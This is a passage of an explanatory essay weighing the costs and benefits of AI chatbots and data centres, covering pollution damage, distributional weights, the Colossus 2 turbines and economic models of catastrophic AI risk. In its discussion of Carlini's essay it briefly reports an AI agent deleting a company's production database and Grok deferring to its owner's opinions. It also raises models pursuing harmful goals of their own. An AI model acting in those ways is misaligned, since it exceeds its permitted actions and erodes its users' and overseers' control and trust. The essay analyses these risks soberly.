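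The $172 billion estimate compares having every chatbot with having none, so it can't justify any particular model. The survey suggests that people could easily switch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued them, and people who used several tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one. If one company withdrew its chatbot, most of its users would probably move to another and lose far less than $124.50 a month.

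Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, argue that larger models often perform only slightly better than smaller ones. They plotted performance against model size or training time on six kinds of task, including finding organs in medical scans, recognising objects in photographs and answering questions about text. On many of these tasks, performance rose at first and then levelled off. Performance also varied as much among models of similar size as between large and small ones, which suggests that design and training matter a great deal.

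Simple methods have done at least as well as complex ones in some practical cases. Logistic regression, a statistical method that runs on any laptop, predicted the outcome of epilepsy surgery as accurately as deep learning did. On the tables of figures that most businesses keep, methods based on decision trees were faster and more accurate than neural networks, the type of software behind language models.

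Developments since then support part of this argument. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year, so progress doesn't come only from size. They also report that open models account for a much larger share of use than before on services where software developers choose among many models and pay for what they use. Some open models are large, but the trend suggests that cost-conscious customers often find a cheaper model good enough.

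The argument is much weaker for the hardest work. The examples that Varoquaux and colleagues chose mostly have a narrow goal and a fixed measure of success, and test scores must level off as they approach the maximum. Resolving the Navier–Stokes problem or working on a piece of software for a day is a different kind of task, for which logistic regression can't be used at all. Leading models now do things that no model of any size could do in 2024. Developers disclose too little to show how much of this improvement came from larger models and how much from better training or longer reasoning, but all the leading developers have kept increasing the computing power they use.

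The benefit of a very large model over smaller ones comes mainly from the minority of tasks that smaller ones cannot do, and for an ordinary question it may add almost nothing. Its advantage is also temporary, because small models soon match it. But developers often train small models on the answers of large ones. Without the large models, today's small ones would probably be worse, so some of the small models' value counts as a benefit of the large ones.

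## Adding up costs and benefits, and who gets which

Chatbots are worth about $172 billion a year to their American users, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, and American data centres do about $24.6 billion of pollution damage a year, according to Muller. The difference is about $147 billion a year, but it omits some large costs and benefits, and it is not enough to judge whether a particular data centre is worthwhile or whether the right people are paying for it.

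### The sum for the United States

For a single year, the calculation is:

net benefit = gains to users + gains to companies − external costs

The users' gains are their consumer surplus, and the companies' gains are their income minus their spending. If a decision has effects over many years, the analyst also has to discount the later effects. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending, uses a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years.

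The table below leaves out companies' gains because Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not estimate them. It subtracts three versions of Muller's damage estimate. The first is Muller's own figure for AI, which assumes that AI causes 15 per cent of the damage, and the second uses the newer estimate of about a third.

| Pollution damage subtracted | From $172bn (average valuation) | From $16bn (median valuation for everyone) |
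|---|---|---|
| AI at 15 per cent: $3.7bn | +$168bn | +$12bn |
| AI at about a third: $8bn | +$164bn | +$8bn |
| All data centres: $24.6bn | +$147bn | −$9bn |

The $16 billion is a stress test. It supposes that all 115.3 million users value chatbots at the median of $11.48 a month:

$11.48 × 115.3 million × 12 = about $16 billion

This figure hardly depends on the answers of people who turned down $500, which account for about half of the $172 billion and which some readers may distrust. It is not an estimate of the total value, which requires the mean. Even on this figure, the benefit exceeds AI's share of the damage. It is less than the $24.6 billion in damage from all data centres, but that comparison is unfair because the damage total includes websites, cloud storage and cryptocurrency mines, whose benefits are not counted.

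*The Green Book 2026* also recommends calculating a "switching value", the value at which an assumption would reverse the conclusion. If AI causes a third of the damage from data centres, the average user's valuation would have to fall from $124.50 to about $6 a month before the pollution outweighed the benefit. If all of that damage is counted, it would have to fall to about $18.

By the same method, harms that nobody has priced would have to be as bad as about 15,000 deaths a year to cancel a net benefit of $164 billion. This estimate uses roughly the same value per death as Muller did. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if suicides were the only unpriced harm, chatbots would have to cause nearly a third of them to cancel the benefit.

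Muller compared the damage with economic output instead. If AI raises US gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.5 per cent, or about $154 billion a year, the $3.7 billion of damage is 2.4 per cent of the gain. If AI adds only 0.1 per cent, the damage is about 12 per cent of the gain. Muller calls these calculations provisional, and they are probably too favourable to AI. If AI accounts for a third of data centre damage rather than 15 per cent, the 2.4 per cent rises to about 5 per cent.

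A rise in GDP also overstates the gain, because GDP counts building a data centre as output even though it is a cost. Total factor productivity avoids most of this problem. Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest of the economists' forecasts, implies a gain of about $20 billion in its first year, and $8 billion of damage would be 40 per cent of that. The forecast is probably too low by now, but the comparison depends heavily on productivity gains that are not yet visible in the national figures. On most assumptions, the pollution that economists have priced is still small compared with the benefits they have measured.

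### What is missing from the total

The largest omission may be the cost of providing the service, since most people use chatbots free and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. The biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and that was likely to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Subtracting all of this from one year of American benefits would be wrong, because the money also pays for other services, serving customers abroad and equipment that lasts several years. But if the companies never earn it back, their investors' losses should be counted, and those could be far larger than the pollution damage. The gains to companies that use AI are also missing, and they may be large.

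The sum leaves out harms to workers and users, and harm from data centre noise, because nobody knows how large they are. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a search that found no peer-reviewed study comparing people's health with their exposure to data centre noise. Leaving noise out counts its harm as zero, which is hard to believe given how often neighbours complain about it. The sum also leaves out catastrophic risks.

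Muller's carbon price covers climate damage worldwide, but the $172 billion benefit covers only American users, a small minority of the billion or more people who use chatbots. US data centres serve many of the others. Correcting this mismatch would probably make the total more favourable.

Growth could shift the balance of costs and benefits either way. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mines, used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8 per cent of the country's electricity. At Muller's average of $101 of damage per MWh, the 2030 use would cause about $66 billion of damage. The report's full range for 2030, 521 to 843 TWh, gives $53 billion to $85 billion.

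Much of that range comes from uncertainty about idle servers. Companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, so the ones that answer requests may run at only about 20 per cent of their capacity on average. Measurements suggest that an idle AI server draws 20 per cent of its maximum power, but some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that it could be as high as 50 per cent. Raising the assumed idle power and workload to 30 per cent each increases the 2030 forecast to 782 TWh. The benefits may also keep growing.

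### Why a good total does not justify the next data centre

Suppose a region has nine data centres that together bring $500 million of benefits a year and do $100 million of external damage. A tenth would give customers faster replies, worth $20 million a year after the operator's costs, but would do $30 million of damage. The region's annual net benefit would fall from $400 million to $390 million, so a supporter could still truthfully say that data centres are good for the region, even though the tenth had made it worse off.

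Decisions about new facilities depend on marginal benefits and costs, meaning those that one more facility would add. For a similar reason, *The Green Book 2026* tells officials to use summary totals only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective.

Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, power Colossus 2, a data centre owned by xAI, now called SpaceXAI. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nitrogen oxides from the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Nearly all of that damage comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Fitting it to those turbines would prevent about 88 per cent of the deaths.

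On a new turbine used for 30 years, SCR avoids $1.49 to $1.62 of damage for every dollar it costs. If some of the ammonia it uses escapes, at the rate allowed for the site's permanent power plant, the figure is $1.20 to $1.47. The equipment is therefore worth having whether language models as a whole do more good or more harm, and chatbot users would hardly notice the difference.

But Mississippi treats the turbines as temporary and does not require SCR on them. If a turbine stays for one year, SCR avoids only about 18 cents of damage per dollar spent, because most of its cost comes at the start. The turbine may then move to another site, where SCR is again not worth its cost for a short stay, and run for decades without it. The result also depends on whose deaths are counted. Over the full 30 years, SCR avoids less than 30 cents of damage per dollar if only the damage inside Mississippi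 is included.

Pollution rarely determines whether a particular use of a model is worthwhile. A demanding agent task that uses 100 Wh causes about one cent of damage at Muller's national average, and most people would not bother with such a task unless they expected more than a cent of benefit. The output's effect on other people usually matters more. A restaurant owner can generate a thousand fake reviews of a competitor with very little electricity, and the national benefit of chatbots does not justify those reviews.

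### Could the winners pay the losers?

On the average valuation, chatbots easily pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, because users could cover all $24.6 billion of damage by paying about $18 a month each.

Collecting that money would be difficult. Half of users would give up chatbots for about $11 a month, so most would probably quit rather than pay $18. Fewer would quit over a charge of $6, which would cover a third of the damage. About 80 per cent of the damage is from greenhouse gases, and many of the people those gases will harm live in other countries or are not yet born. No existing scheme sends them a share of what chatbot users gain, and the test does not require one.

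### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

Many economists think an extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. An analyst can allow for this by multiplying each gain or loss by a weight:

weight = (median income ÷ household's income)<sup>ε</sup>

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a likely range of 1.2 to 2, and *The Green Book 2026* uses 1.3. At 1.3, a household with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and one with twice the median gets about 0.4.

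Acland's approximate weights for American households are 2.5 for an income of $40,000 and 0.5 for $138,000. Suppose a data centre brings $10 million of benefits a year to households earning $138,000 and does $6 million of harm to households earning $40,000:

- Without weights: $10 million − $6 million = +$4 million
- With weights: (0.5 × $10 million) − (2.5 × $6 million) = −$10 million

The conclusion reverses, although nobody's gain or loss has changed. If the poorer households received $6 million of the $10 million in benefits, the weighted total would be +$2 million, and the conclusion would reverse again.

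The incomes of chatbot users therefore matter as much as those of people living near the turbines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much users valued chatbots. If a user earning $40,000 and one earning $138,000 would each want $100 to give up chatbots for a month, the weighted values are $250 and $50, so weighting could increase the national benefit as well as the cost.

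Weighting by income could also count some harms twice. Muller gave every death the same dollar value, whatever the person's income. Applying the weights to that value would make the death of someone earning $40,000 count five times as much as the death of someone earning $138,000. Weights make sense for pollution deaths only if the analyst first values each life at what that person would pay to reduce the risk, which is lower for poor people.

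*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) recounts that the US government allowed weights in its 2023 guidance, then withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, Viscusi objects that the 2023 guidance turned a test of efficiency into a tool for redistribution. Many economists add that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people. In the invented example, if the data centre were built, the richer households could pay the poorer ones $8 million and each group would be $2 million better off, whereas neither would gain if it were blocked. That argument is good only if the government actually makes the transfer.

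Acland supports weights, arguing that the unweighted sum is already biased because the same improvement in a person's life is worth fewer dollars when that person is poor. But very poor households could get such large weights that nobody else's gains or losses mattered. Acland keeps the weights between 0.2 and 5 and admits that these limits are arbitrary. *The Green Book 2026* requires officials who use weights to publish the unweighted result too, so that readers can see how much the weights changed the result.

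### Where the burdens fall

Research on environmental justice examines which groups bear environmental harm and whether that is fair. In the worst-affected US county, the health cost of data centres per household is about seven times the national average and about 200 times the figure in the least-affected county, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (2024), a revised version of Han and colleagues' paper.

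Using satellite readings, Qiang and colleagues found that nitrogen dioxide levels within five kilometres of Colossus 2's turbines were about 50 per cent higher between April and July 2026 than on the same days in the two previous years. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in any year since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Seventy-six per cent are Black and 27 per cent live below the poverty line, compared with 52 and 18 per cent in Shelby County, which includes Memphis. Two-thirds of the area's residents live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

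Most of the estimated deaths happen elsewhere. Nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles over several hours as the wind carries them, so only about half of the deaths are within 150 kilometres. Tennessee has 35 per cent of the deaths, Mississippi 18 per cent and the rest of the country 47 per cent. The $49 million estimate excludes childhood asthma and other direct effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide, which harm the people nearby.

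Google's plan for a data centre near Montevideo led to a dispute over water in Uruguay, a much poorer country than the United States. During a severe drought in 2023, while the centre was being planned, the city's utility mixed brackish water into the supply, and the tap water turned salty. According to government figures, the original design would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. Google later switched to a smaller design with air cooling, which uses less water but more electricity. That trade-off is better in Uruguay than in most places because the country normally gets over 90 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources.

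At a hypothetical price of $2 per cubic metre, the original design's water would have cost about $5.5 million a year. Google could easily afford that, so the plan would probably have passed a cost-benefit test that used the ordinary price of water. But in a drought, a household needs drinking water more than a data centre needs to be cooled with water, even if the data centre's operator can pay more.

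van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose conditions that would catch a case like this. An AI system's benefits should outweigh its environmental harm, it should do as much as possible for the people who are worst off, and it should not push anyone below a minimum level of well-being. The minimum protects people's drinking water however much chatbot users elsewhere would gain.

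The requirement to do as much as possible for the worst off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. It is much harder to defend here, because few individual products could meet it. A hospital's scheduling software doesn't do as much as possible for the world's poorest people, but that is hardly a reason to ban it. Van Uffelen and colleagues offer their conditions as a starting point for discussion.

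### Losses that money may not measure

Weights still put every gain and loss on one scale. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that some goods do not belong on it. People value things in different ways, by using, respecting or loving them, and a price suits only things valued for use. Someone who names a fair price for a friendship has misunderstood what friendship is. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit can measure them.

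Anderson also criticises the wage studies that help economists put a dollar value on deaths. A roofer may take a dangerous job because a family depends on the income, which doesn't mean the roofer accepts the implied price for their life. The roofer has at least agreed to do the job, whereas the residents of southern Memphis never agreed to breathe the exhaust from Colossus 2. The sum uses the same value per death in both cases, so it leaves out the difference between a risk that people accept and one that others impose on them.

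Surveys have a similar problem when people refuse to put a price on a loss. If a family says that no amount of money would make up for losing clean air, taking the answer literally makes the cost infinite, so one such family could block any project. Researchers often treat these answers as protests and discard them, or cap them, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did at $500 for people who would not give up chatbots. Either method produces a usable number, but it counts a family that refused the trade as having accepted it at some price.

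Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, replies that refusing to count does not avoid the trade-off. A state that lets turbines run without SCR accepts some extra deaths to save money, whether or not an official writes the figures down. Counting makes that choice visible and helps correct for people's tendency to worry about vivid dangers and overlook dull ones, such as slightly dirtier air over several states. When something has no sensible price, Sunstein recommends working out how much it would have to be worth to change the decision, which is the same idea as a switching value.

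This is a strong argument for counting deaths but a weaker one for pricing them. An official can report that a pollution control costs a certain amount and prevents about four deaths a year, and defend requiring it without putting a price on the deaths. That works less well across hundreds of decisions, because the government may spend $50 million to prevent a death in one place and refuse to spend $1 million to prevent one in another. Using the same price per death in every decision guards against that inconsistency.

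### Proportionality as an alternative

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to judge whether a government may restrict someone's rights. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a less harmful measure would serve it about as well, and whether the remaining harm is out of proportion to the benefit. A measure has to pass every part, so a very large benefit can't excuse harm that was easy to avoid.

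A regulator could ask the same questions before issuing a permit. Powering a data centre is a legitimate aim, and the Southaven turbines supply the power. But turbines with SCR can supply it with less than a tenth of the nitrogen oxides per MWh. Seven of the first eight turbines on the site had SCR, so it would be hard to believe the operator if it argued, as some companies have to the EPA, that the equipment is too complicated for a project in a hurry. Even without new equipment, running the cleanest turbines first would reduce the deaths by 20 to 34 per cent. The regulator could reject the arrangement on those facts without putting a dollar value on anyone's life.

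Cost still matters, because a cleaner alternative that doubled the price of electricity might not serve the aim "about as well". The test would also be absurdly strict if regulators applied it to trivial harms. For example, a small model could answer many of the questions people ask a large one, but the pollution from an ordinary question does a tiny fraction of a cent of damage, and policing it would cost far more than it saved.

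The test is least helpful when no cleaner alternative exists and the only question left is whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. A judge or regulator then has to weigh some people's clean air against other people's use of a chatbot, with no common unit for comparing them, and careful people could reach opposite conclusions.

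## Weighing outcomes that are extreme, unknown or irreversible

If AI causes a third of the pollution damage from American data centres, the measured benefits of chatbots exceed that damage by about $164 billion a year. Even a very small chance of catastrophe would outweigh this net benefit. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so a one in 20,000 chance of that each year would be enough. Large gains in health could also far exceed the net benefit. Preventing half of the roughly 600,000 American cancer deaths each year would be worth $3 trillion a year.

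The arithmetic is also much less trustworthy at this scale. The $10 million is a price for small changes in risk, and nobody could pay $3,400 trillion, which is over 100 times annual US economic output. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgement, because there is no record of past ones. And an annual sum relies on people being able to change course next year if this year goes badly, which isn't possible after extinction, or once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model.

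### Extreme benefits and extreme risks

In *Are large language models worth it?*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) tries to consider ordinary and extreme harms together. He works at Anthropic and tells readers to allow for that. He wouldn't work there if he thought language models were definitely bad for society, but he stands to gain financially if they succeed.

Some of the harms Carlini describes have already happened, including higher electricity prices, ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine and an AI agent's deletion of a company's production database. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok looked up Musk's opinion on Israel and Palestine before giving its own, which shows how one owner could influence what millions of people read. Carlini also expects criminals to use models to search a victim's files for blackmail material, and governments to use them for mass surveillance. His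 most speculative concerns are that models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or pursue harmful goals of their own.

Carlini compares people who worry about the present harms of language models and people who worry about catastrophic risk to protesters outside a coal plant. Some protesters live next to the plant and object to the ash and soot, while others live far away and object to its effect on the climate. Both groups have a good case, and neither harm makes the other less real. He therefore rejects the view that work on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. He would rather recruit the researchers who are making models more capable, since by his count about 80 per cent of the papers at a leading language model conference were about improving capabilities.

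The comparison is weaker on evidence, because scientists have measured how carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas forecasts of AI catastrophe are disputed. A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. Requiring every advanced chip to report its calculations to a government would make dangerous training easier to stop but badly damage privacy. Carlini thinks this requirement would be reasonable if everyone might otherwise die, and extremely heavy-handed if not.

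The extreme benefits are forecasts too. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI systems that are better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can both analyse data and run experiments. He guesses that they could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That could mean cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, preventing nearly all infectious disease and doubling the human lifespan to about 150.

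Amodei reasons that a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to respond, and he calls all of this guesswork.

Carlini argues that people who justify language models by benefits such as cancer cures can't dismiss the extreme risks as fanciful, because both depend on models becoming far more capable. A system that could design a cure for most cancers would probably also contain a lot of knowledge about designing viruses. The benefits and the risks need not be equally likely, since someone might expect models to become very capable and developers to keep them under control. But that person would need to give reasons for expecting that control, and couldn't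 just call the risks science fiction, because the cures would have sounded like science fiction too.

For the same reason, anyone who expects progress to stall should give less weight to both the cures and the catastrophe. Carlini thought in 2025 that a stall was possible, but it has not happened so far, which makes both extremes harder to ignore. He says he doesn't know whether the models are worth it.

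### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as:

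*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the risk multiplied by *v* is 6 per cent, which is less than the growth rate, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so *v* rises. Once *v* reaches 10, society should stop. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the risk multiplied by *v* is 12 per cent from the outset, so society should never start.

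How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and therefore how averse people are to gambling what they have for more. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society runs the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction over that period. If *γ* is 2, society stops using the AI after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer and accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

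Jones also considers a gamble that society takes only once. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is total well-being without the AI and *W*<sub>AI</sub> is total well-being if the AI works, the highest acceptable risk is:

*δ*\* = 1 − *W*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *W*<sub>AI</sub>

With *γ* at 2 and normal growth of 2 per cent a year, well-being, *W*<sub>0</sub>, is 325 in the model's units. Growth of 10 per cent raises it only to about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5 per cent. Even unlimited consumption raises well-being only to 350. But if the AI also halves the death rate, well-being rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent. Longer life adds much more to well-being than extra consumption does because it doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

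| Aversion to risk (*γ*) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*γ* is the same kind of number as the *ε* used in distributional weights. At the UK Treasury's value of 1.3, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 15 per cent for 10 per cent growth. A government that used 1.3 to assess roads and 3 to assess AI would have to justify the difference.

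These percentages are useful for showing which assumptions matter, not as estimates of how dangerous AI is. Jones says that the annual risks in his first model are "completely made up", and growth of 10 per cent is five times the long-run American rate. The results suggest that cheaper goods and services can't justify much risk of extinction unless people are unusually willing to gamble, and that the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine.

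They also suggest that very poor people have more reason than well-off people to accept the gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more.

Jones's first paper leaves out the possibility of paying to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers it. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP annually, if the money reduced the risk. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

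### When it pays to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until you know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for wild land, which people can build on later but can't easily restore once they have built on it.

Suppose a new technology would bring a country $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it would also do $40 billion of harm in each period. The expected gain per period is $10 billion − 0.2 × $40 billion, or $2 billion. Starting now therefore has an expected value of $4 billion over both periods and passes an ordinary cost–benefit test.

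Suppose that researchers will find out by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. If the country waits, it gains nothing in the first period and goes ahead in the second only if the technology is safe. This gives it an 80 per cent chance of gaining $10 billion, or an average gain of $8 billion. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much as starting, even though starting passed the test.

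The result changes if the country can withdraw the technology, or if the harm shows up only when people use it:

| | Start now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent; researchers find the harm without use | $4bn | $8bn |
| Reversible; researchers find the harm without use | $10bn | $8bn |
| Permanent; only use reveals the harm | $4bn | $2bn |
| Reversible; only use reveals the harm | $10bn | $2bn |

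Waiting is better only in the top row, where the decision is permanent and people can learn without making it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes something close to that top row. In its model, a technology spreads across the economy one sector at a time and may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors can't give it up. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe. In the paper's example, a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, takes 20 years on average to arrive. If 20 years pass without one, the probability that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and add the others as confidence grows.

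In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Adoption is slower in the second case partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

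The 40 years is not a timetable for language models, because the example starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one. Waiting therefore sacrifices almost no benefit at first, whereas people already find chatbots very useful. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a 2022 survey of AI experts about existential risk, so as to include lesser disasters. A more robust result is that companies adopt a technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

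Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that society learns about harms simply by waiting. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use the technology. If people can discover such harms only through use, delaying adoption delays that discovery as well as the benefits.

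Partial adoption can then be the best choice. In Gans's model, the chance of spotting the harm in the first period equals the share of the country using the technology. With the figures above and a permanent decision, starting in two-thirds of the country is worth about $4.7 billion, compared with $4 billion for starting everywhere and $2 billion for waiting.

Both arguments can be right about different harms. Nobody could have learned how chatbots affect homework without letting students use them, and a school that allows them can still ban them later. But a developer can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons before releasing the model, and can't recall it once anyone can download it. The case for waiting, and for requiring approval before release, is much stronger for harms like this.

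Waiting also helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, because a rival might overtake it. Without new safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. At 2.9 months per halving, with all the developer's computing power devoted to safety, that would take about 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months in total. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and the developer couldn't meet both limits.

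Gan's figures show what a delay would have to achieve, but they can't be used to predict whether it would, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Amodei, who wrote hopefully about medicine, now argues that slowing down could allow an extra year or two for safety work.

### Precaution, and the people who die waiting

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a mild version, which says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In 2023 an open letter, which Gans quotes, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 while experts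 wrote rules to make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The mild version of the precautionary principle is hard to object to, but it leaves open how much protection is enough. The strong version is clear about what to do, but the delay it requires can also be dangerous. A regulator who demands proof that a new drug is safe may prevent some deaths from side effects but cause others by keeping the drug from patients. Cass Sunstein has argued that a principle forbidding every serious risk would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it.

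The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this objection to AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, a gamble with probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy whenever:

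(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Life expectancy is a poor guide to whether to take such a gamble. At a 97 per cent risk, everyone would very likely die, and the average stays level only because people would live so long in the other 3 per cent of cases. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He also counts only people alive today, which leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out.

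His more careful versions often favour delay. When the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady progress, the best delay is typically a few years. It is shorter when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He generally prefers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it, since researchers can learn most from the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

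About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying advanced AI by a year would mean missing the chance to save at most 62 million lives, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because even a very capable medical AI would not prevent all deaths from its first day. The calculation has little bearing on ordinary product releases, since delaying a slightly better chatbot by a month might deprive some patients of a better answer but would not lead to 170,000 deaths a day.

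In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though at 58 he is closer than most people to the age at which Bostrom thinks haste is worthwhile. *Radical Optionality* argues for a less drastic response. It wants governments to build the capacity to regulate AI now without yet deciding what to do, because rules may be bad if written too early and ineffective if written too late.

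### Which disagreements are about facts?

Suppose two people agree that an AI would bring 10 per cent growth, with no medical benefits, and a 3 per cent chance of extinction. In Jones's model, the one whose *γ* is 2 should accept it and the one whose *γ* is 3 should refuse, so their disagreement is about values. They would disagree about facts if both had a *γ* of 2 but one put the risk at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

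Much of the dispute over catastrophe is about facts that nobody knows yet: how capable models will become, whether developers can control them, how much a year of safety research achieves, and which mistakes people could undo. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, believe that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Even in Bostrom's model, never launching superintelligence is the best choice when the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares largely because his predictions differ from theirs.

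Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same forecast. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse. People also disagree about whether causing deaths by building something is worse than allowing them by waiting, and about how much future generations count. Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. In one of Jones's cases, with unlimited consumption and *γ* at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI only makes people richer, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI also halves the death rate.

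How averse people are to risk is partly an empirical question, because economists can estimate *γ*, a measure of risk aversion, from how people behave with their own money. Using that estimate to decide what risks to take with everybody's lives is a moral choice, and the people who would lose most may not have agreed to those risks.

For the factual disputes, Carlini recommends writing if-then statements in advance. His example is to support the wide release of open models as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A person who has written that down has a harder time explaining away a worrying test result later, and someone who thinks such a model is impossible loses nothing by agreeing. People can still disagree about what counts as "easily" and how much danger to accept before models reach that point.

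## Should the public or the developers decide?

Formulas like Jones's describe how much risk from AI a society should accept, but no society has voted on one. Executives at the few companies that train the leading language models make most of the decisions, including how much danger to accept.

### Who decides now

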